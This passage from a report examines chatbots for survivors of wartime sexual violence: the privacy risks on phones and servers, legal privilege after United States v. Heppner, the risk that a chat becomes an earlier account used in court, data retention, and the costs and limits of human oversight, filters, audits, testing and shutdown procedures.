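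This weakens the argument somewhat, because most people in Britain who use chatbots for legal questions have someone else to ask. It also makes the practice look safer, since a person with three other sources is more likely to notice a mistake. But the participants came from an online panel, and few survivors of wartime rape have a free advice centre nearby. JUSTICE hasn't yet assessed whether the chatbots' replies were correct.

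Walsh and de Klerk Wolters (2026) wrote *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* for DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of police, armies and courts. Drawing on more than 30 interviews and a large literature, they find little hard evidence about how AI affects justice systems in countries at war, and they recommend introducing it in small steps. But people there already use AI without official approval, and the researchers warn that anyone who rejects it on principle must accept that "not using AI may come at a price, too".

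Their paper applies only indirectly to a survivor's claim for reparation. It covers civil, criminal, administrative and customary justice but leaves out transitional justice, which includes many reparation programmes for wartime abuses. It also covers tools for judges and ministries, not just the public. A tool that reduces a court's backlog can be worthwhile even if people should not rely on it for information about deadlines.

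The Ukrainian pilot offers better evidence on the comparison with rumour, which worked quite well there. Makarenko applied because friends recommended it, and hadn't expected any money. As the pilot went on, more and more applicants heard about it from other survivors. Of the 1,208 people who came forward, only 41 had been referred by mistake and did not claim to have suffered this kind of violence.

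Word of mouth reached some survivors much better than others. Of the 941 people whom the pilot had found eligible by October 2025, 627 were men. The Global Survivors Fund attributes this partly to the many attacks in detention, where most victims were men and often knew one another. Survivors attacked at checkpoints, or at home under occupation, were more often women and more often isolated. A woman who knows no other survivors can't hear about a scheme from them, and may well use her phone to ask about help instead.

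For her, a short statement checked by a lawyer would be better than rumour or an answer composed on the spot. It could explain which violence the law covers, that its coverage goes back to 2014, that a specialist will help with documents, and that a free lawyer can challenge a refusal. It could also mention that the payment won't reduce her other benefits, which the Ukrainian government has stressed. A chatbot could help her find this text and explain the difficult words. It should not tell her that she is ineligible, because only the commission can decide that. La Strada's Telegram bot already does something similar by linking users to a hotline for legal advice.

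Such a statement is easy to write but soon goes out of date. Between May 2024 and September 2026, it would have needed revision when the pilot admitted soldiers, when it stopped registering people, when the law took effect, when the government approved the application rules and when those rules came into force. Without the last revision, the chatbot would still be telling survivors to wait.

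## What happens to what a survivor tells a chatbot

Suppose a woman in a country at war opens a charity's website and types to its chatbot, "Three soldiers raped me at the checkpoint in March. Can I get compensation?" She has told nobody else. Within seconds, there may be copies of her message on her phone, on the charity's server and on the computers of the company that supplies the language model. Her husband could read it that evening, and the police, a defence lawyer or the army whose soldiers attacked her could read it later.

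### On her phone

Many websites for survivors have a quick-exit button. The British government's digital service, GDS, built one for official websites. According to GDS's *Exit this page fast with the Design System’s new component* (2023), when the user presses the button, or the shift key three times, the page goes blank and then another website loads. Without the blank page, a survivor's conversation would stay on the screen until the new site appeared, which could take a while on a slow connection.

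This helps if her husband walks into the room. NNEDV's *Exit From This Website Quickly* warns that it doesn't stop him from going through her browser history or monitoring the phone remotely. An early version of the British button also deleted the last page from the history, but GDS dropped this because it was unreliable in services with several pages and gave people a false sense of security. The button in the Scottish Government's *Hide this page* still deletes the last visit, though not every earlier one. That may suit a chatbot that runs on a single page, but the search that led her there would remain in her history.

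Some exit buttons are also hard to reach. *Click Here to Exit* (2023), a study of exit buttons on 323 mobile and 404 desktop sites, found that cookie notices often covered the buttons and that many buttons disappeared when the user scrolled. A chat gets longer with every message, so a button that doesn't move with the screen would soon be out of sight if it were placed at the top of the page.

She could delete the history, but an empty history may make her husband suspicious. *Help users to Exit a page quickly*, the British government's guidance for its web teams, suggests removing only the entries she wants to keep private. Deleting entries doesn't help against spyware, which records everything she does, including her attempts to delete the history, according to NNEDV's *Designing Websites to Increase Safety & Privacy* (2020). The Week's *How domestic abusers are exploiting technology* describes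 a woman whose former partner kept turning up in places she hadn't told anyone about. A worker at a phone repair shop told her that her phone had a hidden app called mSpy.

| Measure | If he walks in | If he checks the phone later | If he has installed spyware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick-exit button | Helps | Helps little or not at all | Doesn't help |
| Private browsing | Doesn't help | Hides the visit from the browser history | Doesn't help |
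| Disguised app | Helps if the screen looks innocent | Helps unless he recognises or opens it | Doesn't help |
| A device he has never had access to | Doesn't help | Leaves nothing on her own phone | Helps |

Disguised apps work only while abusers don't know what to look for. 9to5Mac reports that the creator of one domestic violence app, then in a pilot, refused to give any clue about what it looks like. Secrecy protects the app's users but makes it hard to advertise, and is harder to maintain as more people install it.

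None of these buttons helps a survivor who uses ChatGPT. By default, her conversations stay in her account and appear on any device signed in to it, such as the family tablet. A conversation with a WhatsApp or Telegram bot stays in her list of chats until she deletes it. A soldier searching phones at a checkpoint can make her unlock hers and read that list.

### On other people's computers

A charity that runs a chatbot may log the text of each conversation with the time and the survivor's IP address. On WhatsApp it also receives her phone number. The model provider needs the text to generate a reply and may keep a copy to check for misuse. Removing her name from these copies only partly protects her, because details such as the checkpoint, the month and the number of soldiers may let someone local identify her.

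Some providers also contact the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that people review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm someone else, and that it may report an imminent threat. A survivor who writes in anger that she will kill her husband could have her conversation reviewed and reported to the police.

Deleting a conversation doesn't always destroy it. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge hearing a group of copyright cases ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. In January 2026 another judge in those cases upheld an order for OpenAI to give the companies and writers suing it 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Both orders could cover survivors' conversations because they applied to ChatGPT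 users in general.

Careful organisations can also lose data to an attacker. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and families separated by war or disaster. An army might want a list of the women who say its soldiers raped them, so that it could intimidate the women before a trial.

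### When someone must report it

Mandatory reporting laws for professionals such as doctors and social workers don't apply to a chatbot, because it isn't one of these professionals and can't commit an offence. But the staff of the organisation that runs it may have their own reporting duties.

Suppose the woman adds that her husband hits their son. If a social worker at the charity reads this in a log a week later, she may have to report it, just as she would if the woman had told her in person. If nobody reads the log, the duty may not apply to anyone, because such duties typically begin when a person knows of or suspects abuse. It is less clear whether the duty applies when an automatic filter flags the message as child abuse and the charity ignores the alert. A prosecutor could argue that the alert gave the charity reason to suspect abuse.

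Some reporting laws cover more than professionals. Texas requires anyone who has reason to believe that a child has been abused to report it, which would include a volunteer or a software engineer reading the logs. A charity can avoid most such duties by not reading the logs, but then it won't find out about a child in danger.

Human helpers can explain any duty to report before a survivor tells them anything, and give her time to decide whether to go on. People who follow the Murad Code (2022) commit to doing this. The code, named after the Yazidi survivor Nadia Murad, is a voluntary code of conduct for people who gather information about systematic and conflict-related sexual violence. Those who follow it also find out whether local law could make the survivor a criminal for what happened to her. Where sex outside marriage is a crime, for example, the authorities might treat her account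 of a rape as a confession.

A chatbot has to show any warning before a survivor can type, because she may disclose a rape in her first message, as the woman in the example did. But people overlook opening notices, as Chayn learned from Little Window, and a list of legal exceptions is even easier to skip. One solution is to start with buttons for common topics and show a short warning before opening a free-text box.

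### Whether a court can read it

Lawyers and counsellors generally have a duty not to repeat what a client tells them. In some cases the law also gives the client a privilege, which lets her keep the conversation secret even if it would be useful evidence. US federal courts have protected conversations with licensed psychotherapists and social workers since the Supreme Court decided *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996. Many US states also protect what survivors tell rape crisis counsellors, though with exceptions.

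The first US decision on whether chatbot conversations share the lawyer's privilege concerned Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud. He knew that he was under investigation and used Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence, although his lawyers hadn't asked him to. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home, and his lawyers claimed that they were privileged. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim. The federal judge gave three reasons:

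1. Claude isn't a lawyer, and privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a human professional who owes duties to the client.
2. The conversations weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy said that it collected users' messages and Claude's answers, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
3. Heppner hadn't used Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. Because he had acted on his own initiative, the test was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Rakoff called this perhaps a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them.

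The documents didn't become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. The work product rule, which protects material prepared for litigation, didn't cover them either, because he had written them on his own initiative and they didn't reveal his lawyers' strategy.

The ruling binds no other judge, and lawyers disagree about it. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call it flawed and say it threatens the legal help people can get from AI. They raise the problem of a defendant who uses an AI translator to communicate with a lawyer. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, defend the decision. They distinguish it from cases about plaintiffs without lawyers, such as *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a plaintiff's use of ChatGPT as work product in February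 2026. A survivor preparing her own lawsuit might benefit from that reasoning, but it wouldn't obviously cover someone only asking whether she had been raped.

In *Heppner*, Heppner's lawyers argued that some of the documents contained privileged information they had given him. Rakoff replied in a footnote that Heppner had waived any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A survivor who pastes her lawyer's email into ChatGPT and asks for a plain-English version, as one participant in JUSTICE's study did, could lose privilege in the same way.

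Even when a conversation isn't privileged, a court can see it only if someone has a legal way to obtain it and it is relevant. Many courts also restrict questions about a rape survivor's sexual history. But in a custody dispute, an abuser's lawyer could ask for a survivor's chatbot conversations about the marriage, and *Heppner* would make it harder for her to refuse. *Heppner* concerned lawyer-client privilege, so it didn't decide whether a counsellor's privilege could cover conversations with a counselling chatbot. However, its requirement of a human relationship would count against a chatbot that works with no human involved.

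A charity could reduce the risk by running its legal chatbot under a lawyer's direction. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, the chatbot might arguably have acted as their agent, as an accountant or translator can. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) recommends this arrangement to businesses and warns that the ruling's reasoning also applies to some AI services sold to companies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel*, the lawyer's direction must be genuine and documented, so putting a lawyer's name on the website wouldn't be enough. Most organisations consider a chatbot because they are short of lawyers' time, and this arrangement requires some of it.

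### When it becomes an earlier account

In a war crimes trial, what a survivor told a chatbot could become evidence about her reliability. Suppose she writes "Three soldiers raped me" to the chatbot, and two years later tells an investigator that two soldiers raped her while a third kept watch. Her message summarised the attack in one line, but a defence lawyer could say that she has changed her story.

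Investigators therefore try to limit how often a survivor gives a detailed account. In September 2022, Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) published *Documenting international crimes and human rights violations for accountability purposes*, guidelines for civil society organisations. The guidelines recommend that a witness ideally give only one detailed account, to the authorities in charge of the investigation. They warn that repeated accounts often cause renewed trauma and inconsistencies, and can make people too weary to cooperate. They advise organisations that still need an account to take only a general one, from someone whom nobody else has questioned, and to avoid taking any from children or traumatised people.

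The Murad Code includes the same warning about inconsistencies and explains why they don't show that a survivor is lying. Trauma affects the order in which people remember events. Shame and fear may lead a survivor to tell part of the story now and the rest when she trusts someone more, and an interpreter may change her words.

Counselling records can also reach a court. In 1998 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reopened the trial of Anto Furundžija. His lawyers had learned that the main witness, whom a soldier had raped during her interrogation, had received help at Medica, a women's therapy centre in Bosnia. The judges obtained records from the centre and heard experts on whether trauma had affected her memory. They found her reliable and convicted Furundžija, but only after a public argument about her mental health.

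A chatbot adds risks of its own because it helps produce the account. Many chatbots ask follow-up questions or summarise what the user has written. The guidelines from Eurojust and the ICC Prosecutor give "Were the fighters wearing army uniforms?" as an example of a leading question, and suggest asking what the fighters were wearing instead. If the chatbot writes "So this happened at night" and a survivor doesn't correct it, she may seem to have agreed. If it tells her that the attack may have been a war crime and she later uses that phrase, the defence could suggest that the rest of her account came from the chatbot too.

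Under the same guidelines, civil society organisations should never record the conversation or have a survivor sign a statement. They should instead write a short third-person summary, so that nobody mistakes it for her testimony. A chat log is closer to a recording, since it preserves her exact words with the date and time. This can occasionally help her. If the defence claims that she invented the rape once compensation became available, a message describing it from before the compensation scheme existed would count against that claim. The log also shows which questions the chatbot asked, while a human interviewer's summary can leave out a leading question.

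Retelling can cause distress even if no court sees the account. A trained interviewer watches for shaking or blankness, offers a break and ends with a neutral subject. If a survivor stops typing, a chatbot can't detect whether she is panicking or has just stepped away. Eurojust and the ICC Prosecutor generally advise against questioning vulnerable people remotely, even when a human asks the questions. But according to *In Our Own Words*, the Murad Code's collection of survivors' views, giving information can help a survivor recover or add to her trauma, depending on how people gather and use it.

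### How much a chatbot should ask

Neither set of rules directly covers an ordinary support chatbot. The 2022 guidelines are for organisations that document crimes, and the Murad Code excludes information gathered for a survivor's immediate care or support. A charity that uses conversations only to help people find a clinic is outside both. If it later gives those conversations to researchers or prosecutors, the code applies, and the charity must be able to show that the survivor agreed to this use. A general consent box at the start of the chat would be poor evidence, because consent under the guidelines requires a full explanation of the risks and the right to withdraw.

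The code's rule against asking for unnecessary detail is useful for support chatbots anyway. To tell the woman where to seek compensation, the chatbot may need to know the country, the year and whether the attack was linked to the war. It doesn't need to know what the soldiers did to her. It could begin by asking what she needs instead of what happened. The abuse-reporting pilot that Falduti and Radu tested has to ask what happened, because it is meant to draft a report for the police.

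Many survivors will tell their story unasked, and it would be cruel for a chatbot to cut them off. It could respond kindly without asking for more, and explain that a survivor needn't give details in the chat if she may want to testify. It could also suggest that she keep any photographs or messages somewhere safe. The interviewers that Eurojust and the ICC Prosecutor envisage would give her similar advice about evidence.

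This caution has a drawback, because investigators may not arrive for years, if at all, and memories fade in the meantime. Survivors of partner abuse often need dated notes for a protection order, so Lea and Sophia help people keep them. A survivor can reasonably decide to write everything down now, but she should know beforehand who might read it. Notes she keeps herself or gives to a lawyer are usually safer than an account she types in answer to a chatbot's questions.

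### Keeping no record

The simplest protection is to store nothing, which is the policy of Veilig Thuis and of Umibot's makers. If the charity and its model provider both delete each conversation as soon as it ends, there is nothing for a hacker to steal from them or a court to demand later. OpenAI said the May 2025 preservation order didn't affect business customers with whom it had agreed to retain no data. A charity can seek such an agreement, but it also has to check whether its web host, backups and messaging app keep copies. Telegram's end-to-end encrypted chats, for example, don't work with bots, so Telegram's servers hold what a survivor sends to a bot.

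Running the model on the survivor's phone goes further, because her words need never leave it. The chatbot would also work when the local phone mast loses power. But her privacy then depends on keeping the phone secure. The FBI found Heppner's documents in his home, so deleting Anthropic's copies wouldn't have protected them. A model small enough for a cheap phone usually makes more mistakes than a large one, and its file is big enough for a suspicious husband to notice. It also won't include a newly opened compensation scheme until she downloads an update.

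The biggest problem with keeping no record is that nobody can find the errors afterwards. Chayn learned from reading chat logs that people were using its chatbot, Little Window, in a crisis. Without the logs, it might have kept the chatbot running. If a survivor complains about dangerous advice, a charity with no logs can't check what the chatbot told her.

An auditor doesn't need every conversation. If a particular error occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* randomly chosen ones is:

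1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error occurs in one conversation out of 200, an auditor who reads 100 logs has about a 39 per cent chance of coming across it, and one who reads 500 has about a 92 per cent chance. The auditor must also recognise the error. A charity could therefore keep a few hundred conversations for a short time and delete the rest immediately.

It is difficult to choose a fair sample of conversations to audit. If the charity asks for permission at the end of each chat, the survivors who are most afraid will probably refuse, and those who had to leave quickly will never see the request. The sample could then miss the conversations in which an error would do the most harm. Keeping only the chatbot's answers wouldn't solve this, because they often repeat what the user wrote. An auditor also can't judge whether a warning was missing without knowing the user's situation.

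Testing a chatbot with invented conversations avoids the dangers of storing real ones. Staff can pose as survivors and check the answers every week and after each change to the law or the model. They will find wrong deadlines this way, but they can test only the situations they think of. Frequent invented tests, with no real conversations stored, seem the better choice for survivors of sexual violence in war, because an army might try to obtain what they said. A domestic violence charity in a safer country has a stronger case for keeping a small sample of real conversations with consent, provided that it tells survivors who will read them and whether that person might have to report what they contain.

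## What different kinds of human oversight can catch

A service that tests its chatbot with invented conversations still has to oversee the real ones. Methods of oversight differ mainly in how much staff time they take and when a person first sees the chatbot's answer.

This example uses invented numbers to compare the staff time that different kinds of oversight need. Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations a week, spread evenly over day and night. Each conversation lasts 20 minutes and contains ten answers. Ten of the 1,000 conversations include one harmful error each. Each staff member works 37 hours a week and takes two minutes to check an answer.

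| Form of oversight | When a person first sees a wrong answer | Staff time a week |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers and filters | Never | Almost none |
| Audit of 5% of logs | Days or weeks later, if at all | 17 hours |
| Handover, with one person always on duty | After something triggers it | 168 hours |
| Live monitoring by one person | At about the same time as the survivor | 168 hours |
| Review before sending | Before the survivor does | 333 hours |

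Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about four and a half full-time posts, and review before sending takes nine. Holidays and sick leave would add to both.

### Disclaimers and automatic filters

A disclaimer is easy to add, but it can't stop a chatbot from giving a wrong answer. The Kenya Red Cross chatbot ChatCare tells users that it may be wrong or out of date and that they should check critical information independently. Its terms also ask them not to share personal or sensitive information, which a survivor could obey only by leaving out the violence. Spencer and Masboungi point out that few people read such terms. A short note next to any deadline the chatbot gives, with a number to call to confirm it, would probably help more than a general warning at the start.

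A filter is a program that checks the user's message, the chatbot's answer or both, and blocks, rewrites or flags anything that breaks its rules. Simple filters look for particular words. Others use a second language model to compare the answer with a written policy.

Signpost, the information service that the International Rescue Committee (IRC) runs for displaced people, built many such rules into an early chatbot. According to Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer*, the software sent the model 166 rules along with each question and the relevant articles. A second tool then compared the answer with 58 more rules, one by one, and rewrote anything that broke them. All this took seconds. One of the 58 rules was to alert a human immediately if a user mentioned self-harm. Signpost was still building a way for users to ask the chatbot for a person.

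Filters can stop insults, explicit encouragement of self-harm and answers on forbidden topics, but they sometimes fail. Spencer and Masboungi mention two companion chatbots that told users to end their lives despite filters meant to prevent it. Filters are much worse at stopping factual errors, because a filter without access to reference sources can only check whether an answer seems right.

Pakzad and Nissani, in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, demonstrated this with questions about asylum. In one, an Iranian in Milan asked how many days he had to appeal against a rejection. Three language models gave figures of around 15 and 30 days, and their answers in English and Farsi didn't agree. One filter, which had no access to Italian law, still rated an answer fully compliant and factual.

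The filters were also inconsistent. Pakzad and Nissani put 30 questions to the models in English and Farsi, then had three filters judge the answers against the same policy in each language. Changing only the policy's language moved the scores from one filter, Glider, by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36 to 53 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Another filter, FlowJudge, gave much more consistent scores but was more lenient than the human rater, especially with answers in Farsi. That rater was one of the two researchers, so the test is better evidence of inconsistency than of how often each filter was wrong.

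Filters can also block good advice. One flagged an answer for an asylum seeker in Croatia whom the authorities had told to unlock his phone, because it classified the advice as help with evading the law. It might also flag a survivor's question about hiding a second phone from her husband. Filters can just as easily let dangerous advice through. Telling a political refugee to contact his country's embassy looks harmless under a general safety policy but could lead to his arrest. A filter would catch this only if whoever wrote its policy had thought of the danger.

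### Log audits

In the example, an auditor reads 50 of the week's 1,000 conversations, which takes about 17 hours. Each of the ten conversations with a harmful error has a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample, so the chance of seeing at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Reviewers who check a sample of conversations see an answer only after the survivor has read it. If the same error affects about ten survivors a week, it will take two and a half weeks on average for an affected conversation to turn up in the sample, and about 25 survivors will have received the wrong answer by then.

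Doubling the sample raises the chance to 65 per cent and takes twice as long. The auditor may do better to choose some conversations deliberately, such as those that mention a legal deadline, ended abruptly or were flagged by a filter. The auditor would still need a random sample to find the kinds of error that the filter misses.

Audits are most useful for finding patterns. For example, Chayn learned from its logs that people were using Little Window when they were in crisis. Audits rarely help the survivor whose conversation the auditor reads, because a service that protects her anonymity has no safe way to contact her.

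Signpost planned in 2025 to have software evaluate a share of its conversations, cutting the time its staff spend on evaluation by 80 per cent. That would reduce the 17 hours in the example to about three and a half. A service could instead keep all 17 hours and use the software to choose what the auditor reads. Software can grade some things well. The model that graded replies for Peart and colleagues agreed closely with the researcher who checked it, but it only had to judge how strongly a reply responded to distress. That task didn't require knowing the rules of a compensation scheme or spotting a missing warning about spyware.

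### Handover

A handover starts when the survivor asks for a person or when software detects a sign of danger. The person who takes over can find out whether she is safe, correct earlier advice and arrange help. Handover does not catch errors in conversations that seem calm. A survivor who has just read the wrong deadline for compensation may thank the chatbot and leave without typing anything that would trigger an alert.

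Software often misses danger when people describe it indirectly. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96 per cent of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 52 per cent of implicit ones. Misspellings, texting shortcuts such as "u" for "you", and local euphemisms for rape also make danger harder to detect. Newer models can do much better. In Peart and colleagues' own test, Claude Opus 5 at least suggested some support in 99 per cent of conversations, even when the user mentioned signs of distress one at a time. That test was in English, and nobody knows how well the model would do with a survivor writing in Sheng or Juba Arabic.

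If a service makes its software more sensitive, staff will receive more false alarms. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 users in the example are in immediate danger, and the software detects 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of everyone else. Staff would receive about 76 alerts a week, of which only 27 would be real.

Even a correct alert is useless if nobody is on duty. Suppose the staff work 40 hours of the 168 in a week, and a third of survivors leave when the chatbot tries to pass them on. The number in danger who reach a person is then:

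30 × 0.90 × (40 / 168) × (2 / 3) ≈ 4

Perfect detection would raise this only to about five, while having someone on duty at all hours would raise it to 18. These numbers are invented too, but services with part-time cover should probably pay for longer hours before better detection software. The person on duty could also answer a helpline between alerts, so the service needn't pay for all 168 hours of the week for handovers alone.

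Some survivors leave the chat because being referred discourages them. Others leave because they chose a chatbot to avoid talking to a person, or because their husband has come home. A handover is easier for a survivor to accept if the person taking over joins the same chat and has already read a summary, shared with her permission, so that she doesn't have to tell her story again. If she is only given a phone number, she has to do the rest herself. When nobody is available, the chatbot should tell her so, say when someone will be back, and explain what she can do until then.

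Some survivors need a person because the chatbot has hurt them. The Mozilla Foundation held a workshop with Kwanele, a South African non-profit that was developing a chatbot to help women and children report GBV. Participants wanted users to know that the chatbot was automated and could connect them with local social workers. They also wanted a clear route for complaints, with someone to acknowledge the harm and follow up with the user. Complaints would reveal some errors that automatic triggers miss, but only those that survivors notice.

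### Live monitoring

A chatbot replies within seconds, so a live monitor usually can't stop a survivor from reading bad advice, but may be able to correct it before she follows it. If the chatbot tells a woman to reset her phone, the monitor can join the chat and ask her to wait until they have talked about how her ex-husband might react.

In the example, 1,000 conversations of 20 minutes each add up to 333 hours of chat in a 168-hour week, so on average about two are happening at once. One person could monitor two, but nobody would be watching the other conversations whenever that person joined one. If survivors arrive at random, more than four will be chatting at once about 5 per cent of the time, and a real service would be busier in the evenings.

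Some services might delay each answer by 30 seconds so that the monitor can cancel it. This would stop some errors before the survivor reads them, but answers would still go out unchecked if the monitor were busy or away. Review before sending, in which the software holds each answer until someone approves it, would be safer.

Trained people also miss danger. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within 12 months of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88 per cent of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. Staff judge most patients to be at low risk, so most of the deaths can come from that group even if only a small share of those judgements are wrong. Still, the figure suggests that a monitor can't reliably pick out the few people in the greatest danger from a short exchange.

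Reading a survivor's earlier conversations might help a monitor assess risk. A Home Office analysis, also cited by Peart and colleagues, found six domestic homicide reviews in which practitioners said they might have assessed the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. A monitor can't look back in this way if the service deletes every chat. Survivors should also know that someone is monitoring their chats, but those who chose a chatbot because no person would read their words may then say less or go elsewhere.

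### Review before sending

In review before sending, a member of staff reads the model's draft and approves or edits it before it goes to the survivor. The reviewer can remove an invented phone number, correct a deadline or add a question about whether the abuser lives with the survivor. The reviewer needs to read the survivor's language and know the subject. Someone who doesn't know Ukraine's compensation rules, for example, may approve a wrong date without realizing it.

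Reviewing the 10,000 answers in the example takes 333 hours a week at two minutes each. Nine posts supply just enough hours, but survivors would often have to wait because the reviewers would have no spare time when several messages arrived together. Keeping three reviewers on duty at all hours would shorten the wait but would require nearly 14 posts. Without night staff, survivors would get no answers at night.

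The best evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from medicine. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It also warns that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to spot. In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so two minutes may be too short to review a long answer to a survivor.

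Doctors who receive AI drafts of replies to their patients also seem to read them critically. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used the drafts little and nearly always edited them before sending, and that time savings were inconsistent. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading, spent the same time replying and sent longer replies. The doctors kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed much of the substance. A service that has staff review AI drafts before sending them, in order to save money, may therefore save very little.

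### Why reviewers stop noticing

Reviewers may become less careful as the software gets better. In the example, one answer in 1,000 contains a harmful error, so a full-time reviewer would see about one a week among more than 1,000 acceptable drafts. The automation bias that NNEDV warns advocates about is likely to be strongest when answers are nearly always right and the queue is long. The reviewer may start checking only tone and spelling. Even an edited draft may not have been checked for errors, since a reviewer can rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong deadline below it.

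*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the broadest case against relying on reviewers. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of algorithms in government, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. He argues that most of the research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies cause harm by making faulty software seem safe and letting agencies and vendors blame the employee who approved its output.

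Green's conclusion and the medical results concern different tasks, which may explain why they seem to conflict. A doctor can check a note against the conversation it records, but a judge can't check a prediction about a defendant against events that haven't happened yet. A reviewer with a current directory can likewise check a clinic's phone number, but deciding whether it is safe for a survivor to go home tonight is closer to the judge's task. Review is therefore likely to work best for facts that the reviewer can look up, and worst for assessments of danger.

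A service can test its reviewers by adding invented conversations to the queue, with known errors in the drafts, and counting how many of the errors they catch. If they catch 80 out of 100, they probably miss between about 12 and 28 per cent of errors of that kind. The test should include omitted warnings as well as wrong facts, and managers shouldn't use the results to punish individual reviewers for failures that a shorter queue would prevent.

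### What the Signpost pilots found

Signpost has piloted AI-drafted answers in humanitarian work, in places including Greece, Kenya and El Salvador. Its moderators, who were already answering displaced people's questions online, checked the drafts before they were sent. *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (The Star, 2024) reports that local organisations vet the information the chatbots use.

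The IRC reports that the early systems met its quality standards about 75 per cent of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70 per cent. It concluded that the answers were not safe to share until staff had reviewed them. If a quarter of the drafts in the invented service fell short, reviewers would have 2,500 to correct each week. If they removed errors as effectively as the clinicians who checked speech-recognition notes, about 300 substandard answers a week would still go out, most of them perhaps only clumsy but some possibly dangerous.

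The IRC doesn't explain how it measured productivity or which faults were most common. Under its quality framework, Signpost judges whether an answer is trauma-informed, centred on the client, safe and honest about what the chatbot can do. Signpost considered adding accuracy as a criterion but thought the other four covered some of it. An answer could still score well for kindness and clarity while giving the wrong address, so a survivor service should score accuracy separately.

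The pilots covered many kinds of questions, and the IRC gives no separate results for survivors of sexual violence. They are still useful evidence because they took place in the kind of organisation that might one day run a chatbot for survivors of war. The large gain in productivity contrasts with the small or absent savings in medicine, possibly because moderators often answer similar questions about documents and services, while doctors must fit each reply to a patient's history. Survivors ask both routine questions about services and questions whose answers depend on their own history.

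Signpost has since moved towards some direct contact. It planned to study where the AI system's answers had failed to decide when the system should answer and when it should defer to a moderator. The IRC has piloted Signpost's AI agents in eight countries, and in some places they deal directly with users. The IRC says a system should respond directly only once it has proved reliable. In an appeal to the technology industry, it still describes Signpost's AI tools as supporting human moderators.

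The Star reports that the IRC also hopes to give the technology to other non-profits for free. A small charity would still have to find moderators, whereas Signpost had hundreds of staff.

### Testing before launch

Spencer and Masboungi describe tests that a service can run before any survivor uses its chatbot. Staff can compare answers with known facts, reword a question slightly to see whether the answer changes, look for bias against particular groups, and send extreme or unexpected messages. For a chatbot meant for survivors, this would include asking about rape in euphemisms, asking the same question as a man and as a woman, and mentioning halfway through a conversation that the abuser has just come home. Pakzad and Nissani recommend repeating tests because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

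A British firm quoted Spencer and Masboungi $170,000 for the first six weeks of such testing, which would be more than many charities could afford. Smaller tests are possible. NORC, a US research organisation, had five staff members from outside the project try 28 prompts on its health assistant, THIA. The prompts covered crises, personal information, fairness to different groups and consistency of answers.

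A test of this size can find common faults but not rare ones. If a chatbot failed one prompt in ten, the chance that it would pass all 28 is:

0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05

In the invented service, one answer in 1,000 is harmful. Testers would need to ask about 3,000 realistic questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. At two minutes each, reading the answers would take 100 hours, less than a third of the time spent each week reviewing answers before they are sent. Writing questions that resemble survivors' own and knowing the right answers is harder, and requires lawyers, medical staff and people who have worked with survivors.

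The results soon go out of date, so a service could keep a few hundred of its most important questions and rerun them whenever the model, the law or local services change. Someone then has to decide what to do when the chatbot fails.

### Who can switch it off

Signpost planned a "go/no-go" procedure in 2025 for deciding whether an AI system was ready to talk to clients directly. Green proposes a stricter process for governments, in which an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency would then publish this justification and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. A charity could adapt this by giving survivors and outside specialists the test results, rather than just a promise of human oversight, and asking them to approve the launch.

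Approval before launch doesn't help when a chatbot gives a dangerous answer at night. The person on duty needs the power to switch it off immediately, without asking a manager or the supplier. Leaving it on by mistake could put a survivor in hospital, which is worse than survivors losing access to it for a few hours. Restarting it should therefore be harder than switching it off, and could require the agreement of a senior specialist in gender-based violence who has seen the error and the correction, and who doesn't depend on the project for funding.

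The service should decide beforehand what would lead to a shutdown. One confirmed answer that could get a survivor hurt might be enough, or a failed test after a change of model. Staff could also switch off only some subjects, such as legal questions on the day a new law takes effect. When the chatbot is off, the page should still show text that staff have checked, with current phone numbers and medical deadlines. Otherwise a survivor who has just described a rape may see only an error message, as Spencer and Masboungi's tester did.

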